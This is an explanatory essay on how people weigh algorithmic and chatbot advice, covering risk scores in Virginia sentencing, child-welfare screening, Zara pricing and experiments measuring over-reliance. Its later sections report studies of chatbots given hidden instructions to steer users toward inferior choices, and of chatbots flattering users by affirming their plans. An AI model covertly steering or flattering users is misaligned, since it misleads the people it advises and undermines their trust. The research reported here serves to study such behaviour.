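In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. For those with low scores, the sentencing guidelines recommended "diversion", a punishment other than jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges diverted fewer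 than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of introducing the scores by comparing eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the change. The overall incarceration rate and average sentence for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, but judges became more lenient toward people with low scores and harsher toward people with high ones, which is similar to what happened in Wisconsin.

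Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this exchange reduced reoffending, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the more dangerous people. One reason is that crime is hard to predict. Even their best model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

Judges also had goals other than predicting crime. Young people reoffend more, so the program gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Introducing the scores made young defendants 4 points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. An analyst who assumed that sentences should depend only on the risk of reoffending would count leniency toward young defendants as an error. *Man and machine* calls this the omitted payoff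 problem, because the analyst has left out something the judge cares about.

Virginia also used scores for sex offenders, but the policy allowed longer sentences for high-risk offenders and not shorter ones for low-risk offenders. Offenders just above the cut-off received sentences about 34 percent longer, yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced the scores. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have, so a low score may have protected judges politically. This is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky, though for Virginia it is mostly a guess.

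Statewide averages also hide large differences between courts. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed recommendations. In Virginia, judges seem to have used the scores less over time. That is somewhat reassuring for those who fear that professionals will come to follow a program automatically, although these judges may just not have found this program useful.

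Studies without random assignment have often been more encouraging. *Man and machine* cites a meta-analysis of 22 such studies, in which risk assessment tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. But the meta-analysts judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the evidence as weak. A state that adopts a risk score often changes other things about its courts at the same time.

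### The same advice, followed unequally

Suppose a program recommends release for 100 white and 100 Black defendants with identical scores, and a judge follows the recommendation for 60 of the white defendants and 50 of the Black ones. The decisions are unequal, even though an audit of the program alone would find nothing wrong.

In Kentucky, judges overrode the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black, according to an earlier study of the 2011 law described in The Intercept (2020). In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial disparities, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants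 with the same high scores.

Laboratory evidence is broadly similar. In *Man and machine*, Green and Chen (2019) showed some participants a program's risk assessments of defendants and compared their predictions with those of a control group. Participants who saw the assessments predicted more accurately, though still less accurately than the program, and made fewer false predictions of crime for both Black and white defendants. But among high-risk defendants, the assessments affected predictions differently depending on race, so a program can reduce errors for every group while helping some more than others.

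Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for a similar pattern, which they called selective adherence, in decisions about public employees. Their participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first two experiments, members of the public were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second, they tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They did this whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm, so the advice seems to have given people a reason to act on a stereotype they already held.

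The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits cases. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but officials also differ from the public in training and experience, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the scandal was the reason, its effect could fade.

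Human decision-makers offer little protection against discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair, and they followed both equally often. They were therefore no better protected than the people in the University of Washington's résumé experiment, who also adopted a biased program's preferences.

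As in that experiment, the bias would have been hard to see in a single recommendation. Changing the program worked better than relying on people to correct it, since the fair AI reduced gender bias, though not bias over nationality. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The participants were professionals, but this was an experiment, and recruiters might look harder at people they would actually have to work with.

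### Calls about children

Child-welfare hotline workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect calls for an investigation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they can consult hundreds of pieces of data about the family, far more than anyone can weigh systematically during a call. The county therefore introduced a program that condenses the data into one risk score, with guidelines that strongly encourage workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, examines what workers did when some of the scores they saw were wrong.

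This is a useful test because nobody had designed the errors, unlike in a laboratory. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, workers sometimes sent cases for investigation despite a low displayed score, drawing on their own experience and on information from outside the program. They had the caller's account, for example. Participants asked about an obscure film have nothing similar to weigh against the AI's answer, which may be why wrong advice harmed their answers much more.

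According to the summary, a larger share of the investigated families also received services after the program arrived. This doesn't establish that targeting improved, because the figure has the same gap as the bail data. Families receive these services only if someone investigates the report, so the figure doesn't measure how many children in danger the workers screened out. The agency also decides who receives services, and a high score could influence that decision.

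*Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, avoids both problems by using hospital records, which include injured children whether or not anyone investigated their families. In their randomised trial, covering 4,681 cases, only some child-protection workers could consult an algorithm while deciding which families to investigate. Access to it reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Serious injuries are rare, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentage.

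In early results from the trial, workers with the tool were less likely than the control group to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones, so the improvement did not come from following the scores. *Better Together?* suggests instead that workers paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm had highlighted, and directed investigations to the children at greater risk of harm whatever their score. Perhaps the score covered the information in the database, so workers could concentrate on information from elsewhere.

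The tool seems to have changed workers' decisions a good deal and for the better, but the agreement fraction would suggest that they had rejected it or even reacted against it. Counting how often decisions match a score measures its influence only if people respond to the score by moving their decisions toward it.

A second randomised trial, in Northampton County, gave a more conventional result. Supervisors there decided which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that over 14 months and 4,752 referrals, supervisors who received a risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities didn't widen. Some of that fall might have followed automatically from the foster placements, which removed children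 from their households. The supervisors already had the standard case records, so they seem to have used the score to decide where to focus their attention.

In one trial, hotline workers chose which families to investigate, and in the other, supervisors decided where to direct extra attention. A ranking by risk may be easier to apply to the second task. Still, both trials showed that a score can help experienced staff without making them follow it mechanically.

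### What an override rate measures

Courts and companies often record the override rate, which is how often staff depart from a program's recommendation, or 1 minus the agreement fraction. The override rate doesn't measure how little influence the program has, though people tend to read it that way, because some decisions would match the recommendation anyway. For example, *Man and machine* reports that judges in the Wisconsin trial who received the score followed it 70 percent of the time, but 70 percent is how often judges who couldn't see the score happened to match it. Judges who saw the score matched it 75.5 percent of the time, and only the 5.5-point difference can be due to the score.

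A switch fraction from the laboratory is a share of the initial disagreements, which an employer's records usually can't identify. When a trial hides the recommendation from some people, though, it is possible to estimate what share of the disagreements disappeared. In Wisconsin, disagreements fell from 30.1 to 24.5 percent of cases, so showing the score removed 19 percent of them. The same calculation works for the other bail trial and for the online workers in the re-arrest experiment, using the answers they gave before and after seeing the tool:

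| | Disagreement without the recommendation | Override rate with it | Share of disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges in Wisconsin | 30.1% | 24.5% | 19% |
| Judges in Utah | 57.7% | 51.7% | 10% |
| Online workers, re-arrest experiment | 38.3% | 34.6% | 10% |

The Utah judges overrode the formula twice as often as the Wisconsin judges did, yet showing judges the recommendation changed about as many decisions per 100 cases in both states. By this measure, judges deciding real cases shifted at least as much as online workers making predictions for a small bonus. The comparison is loose because the judges were setting bail and the workers were estimating the chance of re-arrest, but it doesn't support the idea that professional responsibility keeps people from being influenced by a program.

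These are also net figures, the only kind a field trial gives, so they look small beside the switch fractions in earlier experiments. The online workers' switch fraction was about 18 percent, but their disagreements with the tool fell by a net 10 percent because some workers switched away from it.

Overriding an algorithm can also improve a decision. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues (2025), in which a minority did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups used information that the algorithm did not, but only some of it was useful. The override rate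 alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

Some apparent overrides occur because nobody considered the recommendation. Daniel Garcia, Juha Tolvanen and Alexander Wagner studied hotel managers who receive price recommendations from an algorithm. According to the University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, the managers find it difficult to adjust prices because the algorithm sends so many recommendations. They change a price only about once a month. Suppose the algorithm recommends a new price every day, and the manager looks once in a 30-day month and adopts that day's recommendation exactly. The hotel's price would differ from the recommended one on the other 29 days, so the override rate would be 97 percent even though the manager accepted every recommendation they considered.

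Laboratory experiments rarely produce this kind of inattention, because participants usually can't continue until they answer. A hotel that wants its managers to use the recommendations might have more success sending fewer recommendations than trying to increase trust in the algorithm.

Prices are also numbers, so a manager can make part of a recommended change. Suppose a program recommends cutting the price of a coat from €80 to €50 for clearance, and the manager sets it at €60. An override rate counts this as a rejection, the same as leaving the price at €80. The manager moved 20 of the 30 euros, or 0.67 of the distance, but that isn't a true weight of advice because the old price is what the shop was charging, not what the manager would have chosen for the sale without the program.

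*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance pricing at the clothing retailer Zara, where a program recommends price cuts and managers set the final prices. It examined whether managers departed from the recommendations and by how much. The data came from seven clearance campaigns, over which the company changed what the program displayed (IESE Insight, *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*).

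Managers came to follow the recommendations more often. UCLA Anderson Review attributes this to small changes in the information on the screen, which needed to emphasise the goal of increasing revenue, rather than to a fundamental change in how the program calculated prices. If Zara had rebuilt the calculation, managers might have overridden it less often simply because the new prices were closer to what they would have chosen anyway. Adherence rose only slightly in countries where Zara owned the stores, possibly because managers there had already begun to consider the new information before it appeared on their screens.

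## Do conversations with a chatbot shift decisions differently?

Judges in the bail trials and managers at Zara saw the same kind of output every time, such as a score or a price, but a chatbot's output depends on what the user types. Suppose a sales manager who expects to sell 200 units asks a chatbot whether that sounds right. The chatbot mentions that a competitor has closed and that the last two Decembers were strong, and the manager settles on 240. Because the chatbot never gave a figure, the 40-unit shift can't be divided by the distance between the manager's first estimate and the advice. A second manager with the same estimate asks the same chatbot only for reasons to be cautious, gets several, and stays at 200.

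Political persuasion, in which a chatbot tries to change someone's opinion on a public issue, is a separate subject from advice on a decision the person has to make.

### Measuring influence without a number

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain why the usual measures work badly for conversations. The agreement fraction, the switch fraction and the weight of advice all need a human answer, a separate machine answer and a moment when the person accepts or rejects the machine's answer. A chatbot may argue for both options, or recommend one while giving good reasons for the other. If a user accepts its argument but not its recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on the chatbot.

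People seem to judge an advisor's reasoning separately from its recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants preferred an advisor that reasoned from the values they favoured, even when it recommended an option that didn't come from those values.

For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text the person keeps. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. If a claims handler asks a chatbot for a 100-word letter and replaces 20 of the words, the normalised distance is about 0.2. But changing "we refuse your claim" to "we accept your claim" replaces only one word and reverses the decision, so Ibrahim and colleagues also propose comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs. Neither method shows whether the chatbot influenced the handler, who might already have agreed with it and written much the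 same letter alone.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest following a conversation turn by turn, to see whether an early suggestion anchors what the user decides later. A researcher could ask the sales manager for a forecast after every reply. If the forecasts were 200, 200, 230 and 240, the shift would have begun at the third reply. But asking so often could itself change the answers. Other measures track whether users check what the chatbot tells them, for example by clicking on sources. For personal advice, where no answer is correct, they would measure whether users reached their goals, perhaps weeks later. By that measure, a good decision with an unlucky result would look like over-reliance.

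Randomising which side the chatbot takes avoids much of this difficulty, because the researcher can compare the final decisions of people whose chatbots took different sides without having to find the advice in the transcript. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, who work out cause and effect from data. Each analysed a data set with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent favoured. Participants didn't know this, and the agent made an honest case for its side.

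Participants chose the agent's method 86 percent of the time. They therefore chose method A in 86 percent of cases when the agent favoured A and in 14 percent when it favoured B, a shift of 72 points. Since both methods were defensible, a count of wrong answers would have found no over-reliance. Asking the participants wouldn't have revealed much either, because when they had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

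### Better ratings, same donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with no right answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest with nobody. About 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisors.

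| Advisor | Average donation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The differences could be due to chance. Yet people rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisors, both on trustworthiness and on how convincing its advice was. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words per conversation and gave reasons for its recommendations more often.

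One explanation is that neither kind of advisor recommended anything unusual. The chatbot suggested an amount in 64 percent of conversations, and its suggestions averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 from human advisors. If people would have given £30.40 without advice and moved 0.4 of the way to the chatbot's figure whenever they got one, the average donation would have risen by only 0.64 × 0.4 × £6.30, or about £1.60. The comparison between the chatbot and no advice has a margin of error of nearly £6, so the experiment could easily have missed an ordinary response to the advice, and could also have missed a fall of several pounds.

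An average can also hide large changes by individuals. In the two groups with advisors, people stated a non-binding amount before the conversation, and that amount explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they gave. But two people who talked to the chatbot gave over £70 less than they had stated, and among those with a human advisor, one gave £97 less and another gave £72 more.

The chatbot's suggestions were moderate, although the same model gave all £97 to charity all 20 times when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money. In conversation, it seems to have adjusted to the user. It affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and never openly challenged anyone. Researchers call this tendency to agree and flatter "sycophancy".

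However, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models gave donation advice in line with their own preferences without being told to. The users were simulated, so the models had no real person to accommodate. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated users may therefore misjudge the advice its customers will get.

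### Advisors with a hidden aim

Maier's chatbot had no instruction to favour any amount. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues studied the effect of an advisor with a hidden aim in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (PNAS, September 2026). Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants considered imaginary decisions, some financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option that best fitted the situation and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an advisor for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

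One advisor was neutral, another had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of established influence tactics. Compared with the neutral advisor, the other two moved preferences toward inferior options, by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones. The tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

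The same results look larger as odds, which rose by a factor of roughly 5 to 8. If 10 percent of people would have preferred an inferior option anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 36 percent, not 50 percent.

Participants' opinions of the advisors did little to reveal which ones were working against them. In the emotional scenarios, 87.2 percent called the neutral advisor helpful, compared with 86.5 percent for one of the advisors working against them. Some participants, however, said without being asked that they suspected an ulterior motive.

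Greubel and colleagues ran an experiment in which chatbots promoted one of two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. Promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Averaged together, the two effects would largely have cancelled out, as the shifts did among the Wisconsin judges.

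In that experiment, the chatbot influenced participants just as much when they learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers, argues that the aims built into an AI system matter more than transparency about its use, and that monitoring and audits should check whether its advice serves customers.

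### Learning from an advisor's mistakes

People who use the same chatbot repeatedly might learn when to ignore it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, mostly with psychology students. In the first three, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer each time.

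During the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth it argued against whatever the participant had answered. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and the others never did. These are the shares who adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
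|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one they were surest of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments, and the last two come from a third, which randomly assigned whether participants got feedback. The table omits a few participants in the first two experiments whose assistant was right half the time. People who got feedback were much less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong. The assistant's record made no reliable difference without feedback, and the 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.

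In the third experiment, the assistant gave good advice four times. On the fifth question, the participant's initial answer was always correct and the assistant's was always wrong. Two-thirds of participants gave up their correct answer, which they had been about 95 percent sure of, so relative self-reliance was only 0.33. It was reasonable, though, to trust an advisor with a perfect record.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people at first trust an AI assistant and lose that trust only when they see it fail. The third experiment suggests that feedback can also build trust, because when the assistant was always right, people followed it 67 percent of the time with feedback and 38 percent without.

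In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as often. This fits the earlier experiments in which people relied on advice they didn't much trust.

The third experiment also compared conversation with a one-line message naming the assistant's answer. Participants who got only the message adopted that answer 17 percent of the time, against 42 percent for those who had a conversation. Conversation may have been more persuasive because people could ask questions and raise objections, or because the assistant gave reasons, which the message didn't. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group that read a written argument without being able to reply. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors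 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent of the time.

### Why the donors didn't move

The donation experiment, in which the chatbot's influence disappeared, seems to conflict with the others. Real stakes may weaken a chatbot's influence, but they probably don't explain why it disappeared. The donors could lose some of a real prize, while Sabour's participants only rated imaginary purchases. But Greubel's participants had to choose a fund, and the chatbot shifted their choices by similar amounts. When people saw wrong answers about films, payment reduced the harm only modestly.

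Feedback can't explain the contrast either, because nobody could tell the donors whether £30 was the correct amount, and Sabour's participants never experienced the results of their imaginary choices. The lack of feedback does help explain why an advisor with a hidden aim can go on seeming helpful, since people who never learn how the other options would have turned out have little reason to doubt it.

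Differences in the advisor's aim fit the results better. In the experiments with large shifts, the researchers told the chatbot which answer to promote, and in Greubel's experiment decisions shifted in the instructed direction. The donors' chatbot had no such instruction and mostly endorsed the donors' existing plans. Their small average shift is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to a chatbot that pressed them to give everything or nothing.

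An advisor doesn't need a hidden aim to change decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings. Most experts surveyed beforehand had expected the opposite, because chatbots flatter users and supply arguments for what they already think. The chatbot did both, but the information in its advice generally outweighed the flattery. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the shift. If the same happened with donations, generous people would have given less and less generous people more, which could leave the average almost unchanged.

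The donors may also have held firmer views. Jones and colleagues found that confident people were harder to persuade, but the size of that effect depends on the measure. Without feedback, people adopted the assistant's answer 89 percent of the time on a question they were unsure of and about 43 percent of the time on the one they were surest of. Unsure people would often have switched anyway. The researchers estimate the chance of this as

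chance of switching without persuasion = (1 − confidence) / 2

The formula gives someone with no confidence, who is guessing between two answers, a 50 percent chance of switching without being persuaded, and someone who is certain no chance. Average confidence was 23 percent on the first kind of question and 95 percent on the second, so the formula predicts switching rates of about 39 percent and 3 percent. Subtracting these from the observed rates leaves 50 points of persuasion for the unsure answers and 40 for the sure ones, a much smaller gap than before the subtraction. The formula is an assumption, though, because no group answered twice without an assistant.

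In confidence ratings, people moved about 45 points toward the assistant's answer when they were unsure and about 39 when they were sure, but those who were sure had started further away. As a share of the distance to complete confidence in the assistant's answer, a measure much like weight of advice, people moved about 0.7 when unsure and 0.4 when sure. A firm opinion therefore seems to protect people from the assistant's influence, though far from completely.

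The donors' choices cannot show how much the firmness of their plans mattered, because someone who plans to give £20 and hears that £20 is a fine amount will stay at £20 whether or not the plan was firm. An experiment could measure the effect of firmness by asking people how sure they are of their first figure and then randomly assigning them to a chatbot that recommends £10 or one that recommends £80.

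### Questions before the answer

Many chatbots now ask clarifying questions before recommending anything. This should produce better advice, but it may also make people less careful with it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

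Each task had requirements, and two of the three answers broke one. In one task, participants needed a smart lock fitted within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone do it. An answer could respect that preference and still miss the deadline. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with their instructions, without any outside knowledge.

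People who first answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including those with a mistake. They were also more satisfied, although their general trust in the assistant was no different. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, perhaps because they took the question as a sign that it had handled that part properly.

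The assistant also tailored its answers to what people had told it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer. In practice, users will usually get both.

Zheng and colleagues had also considered planting factual errors, which participants could have found by opening the sources beside each paragraph. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, so the researchers dropped the factual errors. Of the 180 people in the main experiment, 143 said they always or often compare the options and check the details themselves when they use AI in daily life.

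## How much following is right, and do decisions improve?

People who accepted the assistant's mistakes could have caught them by rereading their instructions. Often, people have no such way to check. They may know that a machine is usually right but be unable to tell when it is wrong. In those cases, a measure that treats every accepted mistake as over-reliance counts a sensible choice as an error.

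Fok and Weld give an extreme example in which a person has been right 60 percent of the time at some task and an AI has been right 99.999 percent of the time. When unsure, the person should follow the AI. The AI will still be wrong about once in 100,000 cases, and following it then counts as over-reliance by the usual measure. In another example, a lender cannot tell two loan applications apart because their details are identical, and the AI makes the same recommendation for both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual measure, the lender was right to follow the AI on one application and wrong to follow it on the other.

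Fok and Weld call this "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, in which following the AI is appropriate if it can be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knows at the time. Someone who knows only their own track record and the AI's should always follow the better source, and will then do as well as that source. To do better, they have to recognise cases where the usually weaker source is the better one. Experienced photographers do this when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

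Accepting all the right advice and rejecting all the wrong advice doesn't guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people labelling images with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time but whose explanations let them tell when it is right. Both follow it in exactly those cases, so their reliance is perfect. The AI raises one person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent and the other's from 50 to 55 percent.

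### Following too little, or in the wrong cases

The usual counts can also mislead about whether someone follows an AI too much or too little. The insurance claims handler accepted 14 of the program's 20 wrong answers and rejected only 8 of its 80 right ones, which suggests following too much. Yet the handler ended with 78 right answers, two fewer than following the program every time would have given. Guo and colleagues note that this contradiction recurs in research. People working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet researchers blame most of the loss on accepted mistakes.

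Their solution treats the person's first answer and the machine's answer as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the same choice with a perfect grasp of the odds. For the handler, the program alone was right on 20 claims and the handler alone on 10. Both were right on another 60 and both wrong on 10. The calculation has five steps:

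1. The reliance level is another name for the switch fraction, which for the handler is 16 of 30 disagreements, or 53 percent.
2. The rational baseline is the score from always using the better of the two sources. Here that is the program's 80.
3. The rational benchmark is the score from choosing the better source case by case. If the handler could always identify it, the score would be 60 + 20 + 10 = 90, so the possible gain over the baseline is 10.
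4. The third score is the best one possible at the person's actual reliance level. With 16 switches, the ideal handler would spend all of them on claims where the program was right, and would also keep all 10 of the right answers that only the handler had. That gives 60 + 16 + 10 = 86.
5. The gap between the handler's 78 and the benchmark of 90 then splits into two losses, each a share of the possible gain:

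reliance loss = (90 − 86) / 10 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (86 − 78) / 10 = 0.8

The first loss comes from following the program too rarely, since the ideal handler would have switched 20 times. The second is twice as large and comes from following it on the wrong claims. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the handler lost the whole possible gain plus two more claims.

Switching 20 times is the ideal reliance level only for a handler who knows which claims to switch on. A handler who picked 20 of the 30 disagreements at random would end with about 77 right answers, while one who switched in all 30 would get 80. A person who can't tell when to switch should therefore always follow the better source. How often a person follows an AI is also, by itself, a poor measure of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points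 out that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows it two-thirds of the time, the person's accuracy could be anything from 33 to 100 percent.

Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points scored, because following the AI too much or too little may lower the score a lot or not at all. If neither source has useful information, every level of reliance scores equally badly, so it doesn't matter which one people choose.

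### Why 90 is probably out of reach

The benchmark of 90 requires the handler to know which source is right on every disputed claim, which is often possible only with hindsight. Suppose the claims differ in just one useful way, that some concern cars and the others don't:

| Disputed claims | Number | Program right | Handler right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Everything else | 18 | 16 | 2 |

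The best strategy is to trust the handler on cars and the program on everything else, which gives 60 + 8 + 16 = 84. The possible gain over the baseline is then 4 claims rather than 10. The handler's reliance loss is still about 0.4 of that gain, but the discrimination loss rises to 1.1.

This problem arises whenever every case is unique, as with written reviews. The data then contain only one outcome per case, so a calculation that treats that outcome as certain gives the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance. This overfitting makes the benchmark an upper bound. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and choosing the better source for each group, using held-out data to check that the groups aren't too fine. They used the upper bound in their main reanalyses of earlier experiments and confirmed the conclusions with the lower bound.

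The framework also assumes that people pick one of two answers. It doesn't yet cover numerical forecasts, where a number between a sales manager's own forecast and the AI's can be more accurate than either.

### Two experiments, reanalysed

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes, with 80 people in each condition and 20 reviews per person. The study's program was right on 87 percent of the reviews, while people working alone were right on 51 percent, about chance. Human accuracy rose to about 62 percent when people saw the program's answers, and to nearly 75 percent when they also saw a statement of its accuracy. In a further test, people followed the program more when they saw an accuracy statement than when they saw none, even if the stated accuracy was poor.

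Scores rose from 51 to 75 percent with the advice, but the program alone would have scored 12 points higher still. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that every group fell short of the baseline, and that the benchmark was only slightly above it. When people are nearly guessing, their answers barely help identify the program's errors, so even an ideal decision-maker gains little by consulting them. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and machines can do better together.

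Guo and colleagues also found that discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement than with coloured highlights, while reliance loss was similar. They think the statement helped people pick out the reviews on which the program was better. I find this explanation hard to follow, because the same statement appeared beside every review.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, saw the same weakness in a series of studies where explanations had seemed to help. The AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school entrance test.

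This time, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone in every condition. Showing explanations along with the AI's answer and confidence did not improve people's performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, and Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI on the law school questions more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. This did little harm. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and people achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Making these participants more sceptical of AI would therefore have helped very little. In the hotel review task, by contrast, people would have done much better simply by following the program more often.

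Applying the framework to the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues also shows that people who judged first came closer to the ideal amount of following but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compares accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

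People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent interval, 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever did better alone in each experiment, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below the better of the two.

The right comparison depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a person to make the decision, a court or agency mainly needs to know whether the AI helps that person. A company that is free to automate should compare the combination with the AI alone too, because it may be paying staff who make the results worse. The second comparison is slightly too strict, because it picks the better performer from each experiment's own data, and that performer may have been partly lucky.

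The average hides a large difference. Where the AI was better than people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46. Bansal and colleagues list several experiments of the first kind, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe one of each, both by the same researchers with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
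| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting people's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Fake hotel reviews (another experiment) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

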